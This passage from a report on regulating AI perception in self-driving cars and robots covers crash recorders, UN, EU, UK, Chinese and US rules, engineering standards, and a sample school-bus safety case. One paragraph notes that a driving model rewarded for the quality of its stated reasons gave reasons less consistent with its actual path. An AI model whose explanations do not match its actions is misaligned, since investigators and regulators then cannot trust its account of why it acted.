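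A seven-second recording would have been just long enough for the Uber crash, where detection began 5.6 seconds before impact, but it would miss the start of a slow position drift that takes 45 seconds to trigger an alarm.

The drafts also covered "detected objects". In *DSSAD* (2026), the EC, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changing those provisions and the precision of the recorded data. The resulting requirements belong with the recorder provisions, which are now in Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of GTR 26, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

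An investigator could compare an object entry with the image and see that the car missed a pedestrian in plain view. In an end-to-end car, however, a correct entry wouldn't prove that the detection influenced the car's path.

A more serious limitation is that only certain events start a recording. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by the British research company TRL, gives a collision and a fallback started by the system as examples. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may do so without either event, so an investigator would depend on the vehicle company's own logs.

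In-service monitoring can have the same blind spot if it relies on near-miss measures. In research presented in October, the European Commission tested such measures on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both measures could look normal while a car illegally passes a bus if no child is in its path.

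UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for the recorder to have an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, so investigators should be able to read its data. But they couldn't rerun the scene from that data alone.

### AI in the UN rules

In *ADS* (2025), the industry bodies CLEPA and OICA sought to clarify a statement on the use of AI in the draft of GTR 26. Specific requirements for end-to-end driving have been left for later work. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the working group identify the issues, discuss possible requirements and then consider amendments. It was concerned about limited visibility into how end-to-end systems make decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the root cause of an accident.

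The group responsible for this second phase holds its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. It must deliver draft amendments by January 2029, and its mandate requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A rule that every car must produce a readable object list would be hard to reconcile with that mandate, but a requirement to reproduce a decision after a crash might fit better.

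WP.29 also has a working group on AI, whose draft reference document covers AI for perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end driving. An April version of its risk catalogue, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listed 23 risks and the standards or frameworks relevant to each. The risks included black-box behaviour, training data that differ from the conditions of use, and insufficient test coverage. The group had not finished the reference document by June, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. UNECE has since extended the group's mandate by a year, with a formal document due in June 2027. The document is meant to inform regulators and doesn't itself bind manufacturers.

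The Netherlands proposed in October that companies run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would avoid separate AI tests for each product and new approvals for model updates, which would suit companies that update their cars every few weeks. But a good process can still produce a bad release, as Waymo's school bus recall shows, so regulators would need evidence from each release to support any claims the update could affect.

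Another problem arises when a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier. Britain and its vehicle approval agency are considering how an authority could approve such a system separately. Several carmakers could then share one assessment, but the supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility might be unclear. The carmaker's contract should give it access to the weights and test data for a perception audit.

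### The EU's rules for vehicles and machinery

The EU has binding type-approval rules for some fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently amended in March 2026, covers vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes and automated valet parking. It defines *operational safety* as the absence of unreasonable risk from causes such as a false or missed detection, even when no component has failed. Under this definition, a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun is a safety problem.

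The manufacturer must describe the sensors, how well the system detects and responds to objects, and the methods used to test that performance. The regulation's information document doesn't require an explanation of why the network made a particular decision.

The UN regulation on driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, also covers detection. One appendix gives an example classification of detection capabilities, and another is for declaring what the system can do. An auditor could turn such a declaration into claims to test, one object at a time.

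The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has little direct effect on cars. For high-risk systems, it requires logs, human oversight and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. A safety-related network in a car could count as high-risk, but the Act doesn't apply these requirements directly to products covered by EU vehicle law. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

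The Act originally treated machinery differently, applying directly to AI safety components in machines that needed outside assessment. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026 remove this direct application and let the Commission add AI-related requirements under the Machinery Regulation. For products that remain directly under the Act, such as medical devices, the amendments postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028.

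The Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most industrial robot arms. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. An authority checking compliance can request the data. A recorded decision to stop is useful evidence, but it doesn't necessarily show what the network responded to.

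These duties may not cover the whole robot, because a network that stops an arm when someone comes near performs a safety function, but one that puts soup in a basket usually doesn't. The regulation also requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this requirement covers a network whose weights stay fixed after sale.

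### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised vehicle to drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers plan to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

The Act makes an *Authorised Self-Driving Entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the car drives. TRL notes that the recorder can confirm whether the system was in control, and therefore whether the company or the person in the car is liable. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The Act has no general requirement to explain a network's perception, although inspectors could ask for internal evidence when investigating an incident.

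China's mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. At a UN meeting that month, China's delegate described a national regulation that builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds more detailed provisions. A company that has prepared evidence for the UN rules would therefore still have to check the Chinese requirements.

The United States has no general federal process for approving automated driving systems before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, and a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. GTR 26 doesn't change this unless the government adopts it into national law.

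NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and is taking public comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, testing, remote assistance and data recording. Following it would give a company a better-organised case to show investigators but not an approval, and ignoring it wouldn't by itself break the law.

### What the engineering standards add

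Companies can use engineering standards to produce the evidence that regulators want. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The UN group on AI includes the three standards below in its literature review.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. A typical case is a camera blinded by glare, whereas a broken camera falls under ISO 26262. Engineers using ISO 21448 identify conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and reduce the risk from them. They must also search for hazardous scenes that nobody has thought of. The one-factor tests in an earlier section suit the known conditions, but varied road testing is better for finding unknown ones.

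ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers the data, training, testing and monitoring of a network, and the argument that connects this work to the vehicle's safety. A PAS (publicly available specification) is faster to publish and more provisional than a full international standard. Explainability can support the safety argument, but the specification doesn't prescribe one type of explanation for every network.

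UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including perception and machine learning, but lets the company choose its design and performance targets. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is false. For a claim about detecting school buses, one indicator could be the number of buses missed per 1,000 encounters.

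The EU's aviation agency, EASA, gives explainability a larger role in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from those that pilots or air traffic controllers need during operation. The information must be understandable, reliable, relevant and timely.

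An explanation can affect the outcome when a pilot has to decide whether to follow a suggested route, but a robotaxi passenger has no such decision to make. EASA's explanations for investigators apply more easily to cars, because engineers have to find the cause of a failure in both aircraft and cars.

### Should explanations be mandatory?

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that vehicle AI remain able to explain how particular inputs lead to particular decisions, so that known risks don't return. If engineers don't know why a car failed to detect a cyclist, retraining might correct the error in that scene without fixing the cause. Japan's concern about accident investigations supports the same argument.

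Outcome data also take a long time to collect. US roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025, across many software releases. Evidence about what a network depends on could reveal a shortcut before it causes a crash.

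An explanation can sound convincing without being faithful. ITF uses the ISO definition of explainability, the ability to express important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. A company might try to satisfy that definition with a heat map or a written reason that had little to do with the action. Rewarding Alpamayo only for the quality of its reasons during training made them less consistent with its path, and a legal duty to provide reasons could create a similar incentive.

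A duty might also restrict useful designs. If regulators accepted only object lists as explanations, developers might discard information that the lists can't hold, such as a pedestrian's posture. In an earlier UN debate reported by UNECE, Russia's delegate argued AI is a design feature and that regulators shouldn't set design requirements for it. But the delegate also said that AI systems' performance is impossible to verify, which makes it harder to rely on performance alone. In the 2022 debate reported in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, France's delegate stressed transparency and being able to check that such systems work properly.

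Supporters of judging outcomes can fairly compare ordinary driving skill in networks and people, since nobody examines a human driver's neurons before issuing a licence. But a licensing examiner can assume that a person who recognises one school bus will recognise a slightly different one. The robot that dropped its soup after a five-centimetre change shows why an examiner can't assume this of a network.

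The disagreement depends largely on whether internal evidence catches dangerous faults that behavioural tests miss. Research shows that internal evidence can help find the cause of a failure, but much of that research uses robot arms or simulation. There is little evidence yet that requiring explanations would reduce crashes. The case is stronger for requiring tests that change one object and measure the system's response, because these tests don't rely on explanations generated by the network.

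Regulators could also require companies to keep the released software and enough sensor data to rerun serious incidents. An independent investigator could then alter the recorded scene, for example by removing a bus or restoring its flashing lights, and see what changes. This would cost money and require protection for privacy and trade secrets, but companies could still choose how to design their networks. It seems a better first requirement than a written explanation for every decision.

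### A safety case for stopped school buses

Suppose a company wants to claim in its safety case that its vehicle "detects stopped school buses." That claim is too vague to test, so the table gives a more precise version with invented results.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the approved operating area, by day and night, the released software detects a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm at least four seconds before reaching it. It keeps detecting the bus until the lights are off and the arm is in. It fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. |
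| Evidence from recordings | No failures in 3,200 independent encounters, replayed through the released software |
| Evidence from changed scenes | In 300 pairs of track scenes, the car stops when the signals are on and proceeds when they are off |
| Known gap | Only 140 of the recorded encounters involve a bus approached from a side street |
| Temporary restriction | Cars avoid side streets that join school bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times |

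The 3,200 clean encounters support the overall claim, because they rule out a failure rate above about 0.094% with 95% confidence. But the 140 side-street encounters rule out only rates above about 2.1%. To support the claim for side streets alone, the company needs at least 2,995 clean encounters there. A rule to stop for every school bus wouldn't make up for the missing evidence, since the car has to detect the bus before it can apply the rule.

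The track scenes show that the signals affect the car's path, which a detection score alone can't show. They support the claim that the car stops and stays stopped. The safety case needs this claim as well as the one about detection, because a car can detect a bus and still drive past it, as in the Waymo recall.

After release, the company has to check whether the claim still holds. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses in a month. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would miss about ten, and would miss 16 or more by chance less than 5% of the time. If it misses 16 in a month, the company should withdraw the claim and investigate, though it should review each miss long before the count reaches 16.

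The company needs an independent source, such as the location records of school bus operators, to count the school bus encounters that its software missed. Its own logs won't show them, because a car doesn't log a bus it fails to detect.
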